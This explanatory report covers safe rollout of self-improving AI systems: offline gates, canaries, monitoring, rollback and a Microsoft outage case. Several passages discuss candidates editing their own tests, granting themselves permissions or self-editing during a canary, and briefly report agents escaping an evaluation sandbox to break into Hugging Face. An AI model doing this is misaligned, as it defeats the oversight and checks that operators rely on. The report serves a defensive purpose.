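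The totals also don't show when only a few runs tested an uncommon condition. If each run is a session and 5% of sessions include a long break, only 40 of the 800 clean runs tested that condition. The bound for those sessions is 3/40, or 7.5%, which is twenty times the overall bound.

### Changes that can go ahead automatically

Since AI can propose changes faster than reviewers can check them, some teams will want to let certain kinds of change through automatically. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes an agent system that can tighten its own safety policy without approval but needs a person to approve any loosening. Software compares the old and new rules to determine whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, so the proposer cannot just label its own change as safe. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect on a set of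 stored cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong.

In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the risk-score threshold for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59. It adopted this change automatically because more actions would trigger a notification.

The rule suits permissions well, since an agent that mistakenly gives up access usually does less harm than one that mistakenly gains it. But a stricter policy is not always safer. A refund agent that cuts its limit from $500 to $5 fails almost every customer who needs a refund, and too many notifications can lead staff to approve them without reading them. Soni's stored cases include a check for false alarms, but they may not represent next month's work. Changes that tighten a policy should therefore also go through a canary that measures how much legitimate work they block.

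Many changes are neither stricter nor looser, so the direction rule doesn't settle whether to adopt them. For example, an instruction to search before answering makes the agent more careful but slower. The evidence for the whole system is also limited, because Soni ran all the tests and the exhaustive checks cover only simplified models with 72 to 291 possible states. These models leave out the learned component that assigns risk scores.

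The FDA uses a different criterion, which is whether a plan it has authorized covers the change. A manufacturer can submit this predetermined change control plan along with an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorizes the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application.

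The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance, though the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and invited comments until 19 October. That paper is neither guidance nor policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, so it has not changed the status of predetermined change control plans.

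A software team could write a similar plan for its own use. It might let an AI system reword search instructions, but not add tools, as long as the new version passes named tests and goes through a canary release. The team would then set the tests before anyone had a favourite candidate. However, someone has to foresee each kind of change the plan covers, and an AI system may propose other kinds, which should go back to ordinary review.

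### Naming the cases that should change

A proposer that understands its change should be able to predict which cases the change will improve. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *AskALCF* when trying to improve a diagnostic program at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre. The centre's users ask an AI assistant questions, and the program diagnoses why the assistant's answers fail, for example because the documentation lacks the information or the search did not find it.

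For each edit, a person named the target cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. The researchers accepted an edit only if both predictions held. They also tested a null edit, which reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. This edit still changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, with only two cases in common. A team that saw an edit change ten diagnoses could easily mistake this noise for an effect.

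The researchers accepted three edits and rejected nine. The program's agreement with human experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 cases held out of the design work. On those 52 cases, the second edit added only two agreements and the third only one, changes that a null edit could also produce through variation between runs. The first edit has stronger support because it reused stored outputs, which removed that variation, and it corrected nine diagnoses across the full set without making any correct diagnosis wrong.

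A separate experiment on the assistant itself shows how much a null run can matter. The assistant often asked users for details it did not need, so the researchers changed its prompt and replayed 288 questions. With Claude Opus 4.8, clarifying questions fell from 145 in the original run to 101. But a null run with the original prompt gave only 128, so the better estimate of the new prompt's effect is a drop of 27, not 44.

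The revised prompt also made the assistant more likely to skip questions it should have asked, with such cases rising from 4 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17 to 24 for GPT-5.6. Jiang and colleagues left the trade-off to experts and did not deploy the change automatically. If the experts think the trade-off is worthwhile, the evidence supports a small canary that measures both unnecessary and missing questions.

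Target and control cases require fewer resources than EGE's full bound and make it easier to recognize an improvement that is due to chance. But they detect regressions only in the abilities the controls cover. The AskALCF results also all come from offline tests.

### Whether production is the only real test

Some engineers doubt that offline tests are worth this effort. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) make a careful case for letting an agent revise its own harness during live work. They argue that many teams have no suitable benchmark, and cite a study in which 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without one. Benchmarks also become outdated, and testing each revision on tasks that last days or weeks is expensive. They add that an agent that learns during live work gets its evidence from the conditions in which it is used.

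Offline tests missed the failures of GPT-4o and Claude Code, which gives this argument some support. Some evidence comes only from live use.

This does not mean that a change should start in production. Sonnet 4's routing fault was in production for more than three weeks before Anthropic fixed it, and GPT-4o's live test favoured the faulty version. Production is a good test only when the team has a fair comparison and a measure that can reveal the fault. Without them, the team may learn nothing from the failures users encounter.

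The results for Exo come mainly from settings where mistakes do little harm and success is easy to measure. On AppWorld, a benchmark of requests involving everyday apps, agents with and without the ability to edit their harness both passed 96.9% of new tasks. Self-editing reduced the average model cost from $0.359 to $0.141 per task. But the agents had first practised on 50 tasks with a grader's feedback, which Krentsel and colleagues themselves argue many teams would lack. In an online game, self-editing lowered costs for repetitive goals but raised them for quests that each required different steps. Krentsel and colleagues say Exo has handled roughly 10,000 tasks in production, but they do not report how often its revisions caused harm there.

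When no benchmark exists, a shadow run is a good choice because it needs only current requests and people to judge a sample of the answers. For long tasks in which an agent acts on outside systems, the first realistic test may be limited production with a person approving each action. Both produce evidence from real work while limiting the damage an untested revision can do.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the consequences of a bad revision. If a bad revision wastes a few cents and the agent can see that it failed, learning in production is sensible. If the harm is permanent or hard to notice, the team needs evidence before users are exposed. The FDA is similarly considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*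 (2026). Krentsel and colleagues themselves call it an open question how to match the amount of testing to a revision's consequences.

### Why a candidate must not control its grader or permissions

Exo keeps a few things out of the agent's reach, including the record of its past actions and the program that activates revisions. By default, that program checks only that the new code builds.

If a candidate can edit its own tests, a higher score may mean better work or an easier test, and nobody can tell which from the score. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) recommends letting a coding agent propose new skills but not change its security tests or expand its permissions. An unsafe skill affects only the tasks that use it, whereas a weakened approval process can let in many unsafe skills. The separation between a candidate and its tests also has to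 cover indirect influence. For example, a grader trained on outputs it previously approved may become more confident in its own mistakes.

Even a grader that the candidate cannot tamper with may favour risky changes. Gong and colleagues give the example of two proposals that lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time. The average is 20%, but a gate that always picks the second, perhaps because that proposal completes more tasks, raises the rate to 30%. A team can detect this by keeping rejected candidates and scoring them with a separate safety test.

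Staged deployment limits harm only if the candidate cannot change its own exposure. Suppose a canary gives an agent 1% of requests and read-only access to a customer database. If the agent can grant itself write access, a single request could damage every customer's record. A separate system should therefore set the traffic share and permissions and be able to stop the canary. The candidate also should not edit itself during the canary, because the version in service would no longer be the one that passed the tests. In Soni's system, the agent can propose only certain kinds of policy rule, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so it cannot propose changes to the code that evaluates it.

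A sandbox likewise limits harm only if its isolation holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

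## Monitoring a staged change and rolling it back

Limits on traffic and permissions reduce the damage a faulty candidate can do, but someone still has to notice the fault and restore the incumbent. A team should plan how to do both before the candidate receives its first request, because a small drop in quality can take days to detect and some of the candidate's effects may remain after a rollback.

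### What to measure at each stage

| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Crashes, task success and protected capabilities on stored cases, and attempts to use forbidden tools |
| Shadow run | Errors, response time and cost on live requests, graded samples of the unused answers, and the tool actions the candidate would have taken |
| Canary | The same measurements for candidate and control, split by user group and session type, plus completed tool actions and complaints |
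| Limited production | Results in long sessions and for returning users, errors in stored memory, and how often people refuse the actions an agent proposes |
| Full deployment | Errors and response time at peak load, graded samples of answers, protected capabilities against a fixed older version, and complaints |

Error counts and response times are available within minutes and need no grading, so they suit automatic alarms. They cannot replace measures of task success, because they miss silent failures such as Claude's bad answers to misrouted requests. Complaints arrive later and come from an unrepresentative group of users, but they can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure.

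Google advises ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. Each metric needs an acceptable range. If the range is too narrow, repeated false alarms lead operators to ignore the canary or switch it off. For a web service, Google prefers error codes and response time to processor use, which can rise without affecting users.

For an agent with tools, the team should also track how often it takes each kind of action. Suppose a support agent normally issues a refund in 4% of conversations and the candidate does so in 9%. The team should stop the candidate and read some transcripts even if customer ratings have gone up, because the extra refunds may explain the higher ratings.

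### Why the control must run at the same time

A team that compares this week's candidate with last week's incumbent cannot tell whether the candidate or something else caused a difference. At Alibaba's sports service, the share of questions that needed the database was 20 points higher during the playoffs than in the offseason. If the service answered 80% of database questions and 65% of the others correctly, its average would fall by 3 points from the playoffs to the offseason without any change to the software. A control that runs during the same hours as the candidate receives the same mix of questions.

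The control should also resemble the canary in other ways, such as how recently its servers started. A newly started server has empty caches, so it may respond more slowly at first whichever version it runs. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, starts some new servers with the candidate and others with the old version, then compares these two groups instead of using the long-running servers as the control.

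Even a simultaneous control can hide a problem when both versions share a resource. If the candidate overloads a database that both use, the control slows down too, and the difference between them looks small. An absolute limit, such as stopping whenever the overall error rate passes 2%, guards against this. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. At four days per canary, a service could then test about 90 changes a year, which is one reason to filter an AI system's proposals offline first.

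### How long it takes to detect a small drop

Suppose the incumbent completes 70% of tasks, and the team wants to know if the candidate completes only 67%. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two rates, and let the control be k times as large as the canary. The number of graded canary tasks required is about

n = 7.85 × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. With equal groups (k = 1), the canary needs about 3,760 tasks. With a control 99 times larger, as in a 1% canary, it needs about 1,950. At 1,000 canary tasks a day, collecting them takes two to four days.

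The large control group reduces the number of canary tasks needed but requires about 193,000 graded control tasks, which is practical only if software does the grading. If people do it, equal groups require far less work, with about 7,500 graded tasks in total.

By the time the team detects the drop, the canary will have failed about 60 to 110 more tasks than the incumbent would have. That many extra failures may be acceptable if they are wrong sports answers, but not if they are deleted customer records.

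The formula treats every task as independent, but Lonkar warns that tasks from the same user or session often succeed or fail together, so counting them separately understates the uncertainty. If each user contributes ten tasks and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, the team needs 2.8 times as many tasks, or about 5,450 in the canary with the large control.

### Checking the results every day

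The 5% false-alarm rate applies when the team reads the test once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but most teams check a canary daily. A team that makes ten equally spaced checks and rolls back at the first "significant" difference will reject a harmless candidate about 19% of the time, because random noise can cross the significance threshold at any check.

Lonkar therefore requires either a sequential test, which stays valid under repeated checks, or fixed operational limits. The simplest sequential method divides the 5% among the planned checks. With four checks, each uses 1.25%, and detecting the 3-point drop at a given check takes about 2,770 canary tasks instead of 1,950. But the team can act early on a serious fault, because a fall from 70% to 60% would almost certainly show up in the first 1,000 tasks.

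Some events need no statistics. If the candidate deletes a record without authorization, the canary should end immediately.

A lack of alarms does not rule out a regression. Suppose that after one day the canary and its much larger control both have a success rate of 70%. The uncertainty is still nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the candidate could be almost 3 points worse. The decision to expand the release should therefore depend on a non-inferiority test. CloudKitchens similarly rolls back soon after a check fails but waits longer before promoting a candidate.

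### Faults in small groups

Suppose 5% of tasks come from sessions that resume after a long break, and the candidate's success rate in those sessions falls from 70% to 50%. The overall rate falls by only 1 point. Detecting that 1-point drop takes about 17 days at 1,000 canary tasks a day with the large control. Detecting the 20-point drop within the affected sessions takes about 50 tasks, which is one day's worth.

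Splitting the results creates more opportunities for false alarms, just as testing many candidates does. Dividing the 5% among 20 groups corrects for this but raises the requirement from about 50 tasks to 95, or roughly two days. The team should choose the groups before the canary starts, based on conditions that the change is likely to affect.

An average can also hide a shift from one kind of error to another. Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, tested a system that detects fake medical scans. Its model's weights stayed fixed, but over 20 rounds the model proposed notes and image-analysis tools for itself, and the system kept those that passed an acceptance test. In one run, the system accepted seven changes in a single round after each had looked safe alone. Its final accuracy was 83%, but it caught only 72% of the fakes, compared with 99% before any learning. The average stayed high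 because the system had become much better at passing genuine scans. Chen and Feng then added a check that rejects a whole batch of changes if the result for either kind of scan moves sharply.

The monitoring software can also have bugs. A five-character bug in the same project made the acceptance test score every comparison as a tie, so it accepted every proposal for a day. The test now has to reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct, or the system ignores its result. A team running canaries could check its alarms in a similar way by occasionally deploying a deliberately broken version to test traffic.

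### What canaries caught at CloudKitchens

Before CloudKitchens used canaries, bad deployments caused well over 75% of its outages and could take more than an hour to find and reverse. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. Compared with the previous quarter, the company caught 82% more bad releases with 28% more canary releases, so the number caught per canary rose by about 42%.

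These figures suggest that the improved system found more faults, but engineers may also have written more faulty releases that quarter. CloudKitchens measures false alarms and missed faults but does not publish the rates, and it uses a language model to classify most of the releases for those measurements. The article gives the share of releases that go through a canary as over 80% in one place and nearly three-quarters in another. It also does not report how many of the blocked releases contained AI-written code.

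CloudKitchens' early canaries missed some faulty releases. When a release accidentally deleted part of a service, the canary had no matching measurement to compare with the control, so nothing looked wrong. In other cases, a release changed the format of shared data to one the old version could not read. The canary then had a lower error rate than the control, because only the new version understood the new format. CloudKitchens now also follows important requests through all the services involved, which can reveal failing orders even when the changed service looks healthy.

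At first, any failed check at CloudKitchens caused a rollback, and the false alarms frustrated engineers. The company now sorts checks into three levels. Critical checks trigger an immediate rollback, warnings alert an engineer who decides whether to roll back, and experimental checks only record data. A check can move up a level once it has proved reliable.

### What a short canary cannot catch

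Some faults build up slowly. Suppose a server has 10 GB of spare memory and the candidate fails to release 50 MB an hour. The server runs out after about eight days, so a two-day canary ends without an error. The team could still see memory use rising by 1.2 GB a day. A warning is a better response than an automatic rollback, because memory use also rises for harmless reasons.

Other faults appear only when the system is in a rare state. If a particular combination of load and missing servers arises on 1% of days, a seven-day canary has only about a 7% chance of including it. Sending more requests through the canary on the other days does not help. Such a latent fault can remain in full deployment for months before the conditions that trigger it occur.

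### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many people lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle incoming connections. The defect was specific to the configuration Exchange Online used. Microsoft says that AI tools did not cause the outage, but the incident is an example of how a change can pass a staged release and fail much later.

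The defect came from a fix that Microsoft began rolling out in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the company's workplace software, as saying that the fix went through the normal staged process, spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without any observed problem. Under some loads, tasks on a server had to queue for the same internal resource until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests concentrated on weaker machines. Weaker machines are a sensible place to check whether an update is too demanding for old hardware, but concentrating on them makes it harder to find a fault that grows with the number of cores.

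Three conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the main outage, Teams traffic automatically moved to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, which would raise the load on each remaining server by about 16% even without the Teams traffic. North American traffic then reached its daily peak. Lamanna first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, Microsoft was deploying the latest version of the service at the time.

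As servers failed, the traffic system sent their requests to the remaining ones, which failed in turn. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. A separate fault prevented the partitions from containing the failure.

Day's *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* reports that engineers first reversed recent updates, which had no effect because the faulty change was months old. Lamanna said that the usual rollback tools and feature switches could not quickly remove it either. Engineers had to build a new update that restored the earlier code. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists the steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again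 and return it to the pool. Servers that came back too soon failed again under the waiting traffic. The first servers received the repair at 7:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the main outage began. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* puts the end of active disruption at 16:10 that day.

A longer soak period would probably not have prevented the outage. Even 100 days without a failure are limited evidence about a condition that depends on the day's load. If each day counts as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3% a day, or about one failure a month. A load test on the newer machines, with extra traffic and a seventh of the servers missing, would have had a much better chance of finding the fault before release. Since no team can test every combination, the service also needs ways to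 survive an unknown fault, such as refusing some requests so that the remaining servers stay up. Microsoft included this in its plans after the outage.

### Rollback as a tested procedure

Before a canary begins, the team should write down what will stop it and name someone with the authority to do so. That person should be able to act without persuading the people who want the change released. The team also needs a complete copy of everything the incumbent depends on, which for an AI system usually includes the following:

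- The exact model, prompt and settings, each under a fixed version number. A label such as "latest" may point to something different by the time of the rollback, and a provider may have withdrawn the old model.
- Routing rules, with a decision about conversations already in progress. Some can finish on the candidate, but if it is causing harm they should move at once.
- Tool versions and permissions. An old prompt may call a tool by a name that no longer exists.
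- Stored data that the incumbent can read. If the candidate renames a field in customer records, it should keep writing the old field until the team no longer expects to roll back.
- Snapshots of the agent's memory, or a tested way to reverse changes to it.
- Enough spare servers for the incumbent to take back all the traffic, and a plan to return that traffic gradually.

Lonkar recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance. An older Microsoft outage, in September 2020, supports this advice. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* explains that a fault in the deployment system sent an update meant for an internal test group to every group at once. The automated rollback then failed because the system's records were corrupted, so engineers had to change the configuration by hand. Many customers could not read the status updates because the page required the login service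 that was down. Microsoft afterwards ran wider and more frequent rollback drills. A team's drill should include the case where the deployment system is unavailable.

A drill also shows how long recovery takes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore an earlier GPT-4o, and Anthropic's 2025 routing fix took two weeks to reach every platform. If a candidate can do serious harm within an hour, being able to roll it back within a day does not justify giving it more exposure.

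During a canary, the team should keep one record of both version numbers, the start and end times, the number of requests, the alarms and the reason for any rollback. At Microsoft in November, by contrast, diagnostic information was spread over several tracking systems, and engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats. In a memo quoted by IBTimes UK, an executive called the response a "fog of war".

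### What an old snapshot throws away

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier snapshot removes any bad lessons stored since then, but also the useful ones. Chen and Feng tried automatic rollback in MedForge-RSI. Whenever the test score fell by more than 3 points, the system restored its best earlier snapshot. This lowered final accuracy by 4.5 points, which they attribute to the loss of later learning.

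The size of that loss is uncertain. The baseline appears to be a run that scored 87.0%, the best single result in the study. When Chen and Feng repeated that configuration with other training images, it scored 76.5% and 74.5%, so the three runs averaged 79.3%. The same detector without learning scored 79.5%. A score 4.5 points below 87.0% would be 82.5%, still above the average without rollback, so one run is not enough to show that restoring snapshots does harm. The test also had only 200 images, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points.

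The explanation is still plausible, and the rollback trigger was sensitive. A net loss of seven correct answers on 200 images, which could happen by chance, was enough to discard several rounds of work. Requiring the drop to recur on new images before restoring a snapshot would reduce unnecessary loss of work.

If the agent labels each memory with the version that wrote it, the team can set aside the faulty version's entries after a rollback and keep the rest. Some later entries may build on the faulty ones, though, so the team has to test the remaining memory before the agent relies on it. If the faulty entries could cause serious harm, restoring the whole snapshot is safer, even though the agent loses what it has learned since the snapshot was taken.

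### Effects that rollback cannot undo

Restoring the old configuration stops the candidate from making new decisions but does not undo its past actions. Suppose a refund agent issues 300 refunds during a canary and 12 are wrong. After restoring the old prompt, the team still has to find those 12 refunds and decide whether to reclaim the money or write it off. Finding them is much easier if the payment log records which version issued each refund.

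Actions the candidate has scheduled can also run after the rollback. An email due tomorrow may be in a queue that reverting the prompt does not affect, so the recovery procedure should pause the queue first.

A compensating action seldom restores things exactly. A second email can correct a false statement, but some recipients will already have acted on the first. For a leaked home address, there may be no adequate compensation. If a repair script crashes halfway and someone runs it again, it may also charge the same customers twice unless it checks which cases are complete. Compensation, like rollback, therefore needs testing before the canary starts.

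A service can often make an action reversible for a while, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or hiding deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. During the Microsoft outage, Exchange Online extended the period for retrying undelivered messages from 24 to 48 hours. According to El Cronista, Microsoft found no business messages that were permanently lost. A delay helps only if monitoring can detect the fault before the delay ends, so a ten-minute hold offers little protection against an error that takes two days to notice.

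A person should see the exact action, its target and the number of records affected before approving any remaining irreversible step. If the system automatically holds back ordinary emails, reviewers have fewer of these decisions to make and are more likely to read each one.

### When a rolled-back change may return

Under Lonkar's proposed rules, a corrected version is a new candidate and needs fresh test cases. It should also start again at a small exposure, even if the previous version had reached half of all traffic.

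The team should turn the failure into a permanent test. They can check the test by confirming that it fails on the version that was rolled back and passes on the corrected one. The team also needs new, similar cases, since an automated improver can easily learn to pass the one example it has seen. The next canary must include the condition that caused the failure, because otherwise a clean result won't show whether the repair works.

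A rollback is sometimes a false alarm, for example when a network fault affects only the canary's servers. The same version may then be redeployed, but the new attempt should count against the overall error budget, because every retry gives a harmful candidate another chance to pass.

Emergencies make these rules harder to follow. IBTimes UK's report describes a separate incident in which an urgent Microsoft fix took five to six days to reach the whole world. The company now wants urgent security fixes to get there safely within an hour, which leaves almost no time to find slow or rare faults in the fix. If an earlier version without the dangerous fault is still available, returning to it is usually safer than sending new code everywhere. Otherwise, the team may have to release the fix quickly and finish testing afterwards, with the rollback ready.
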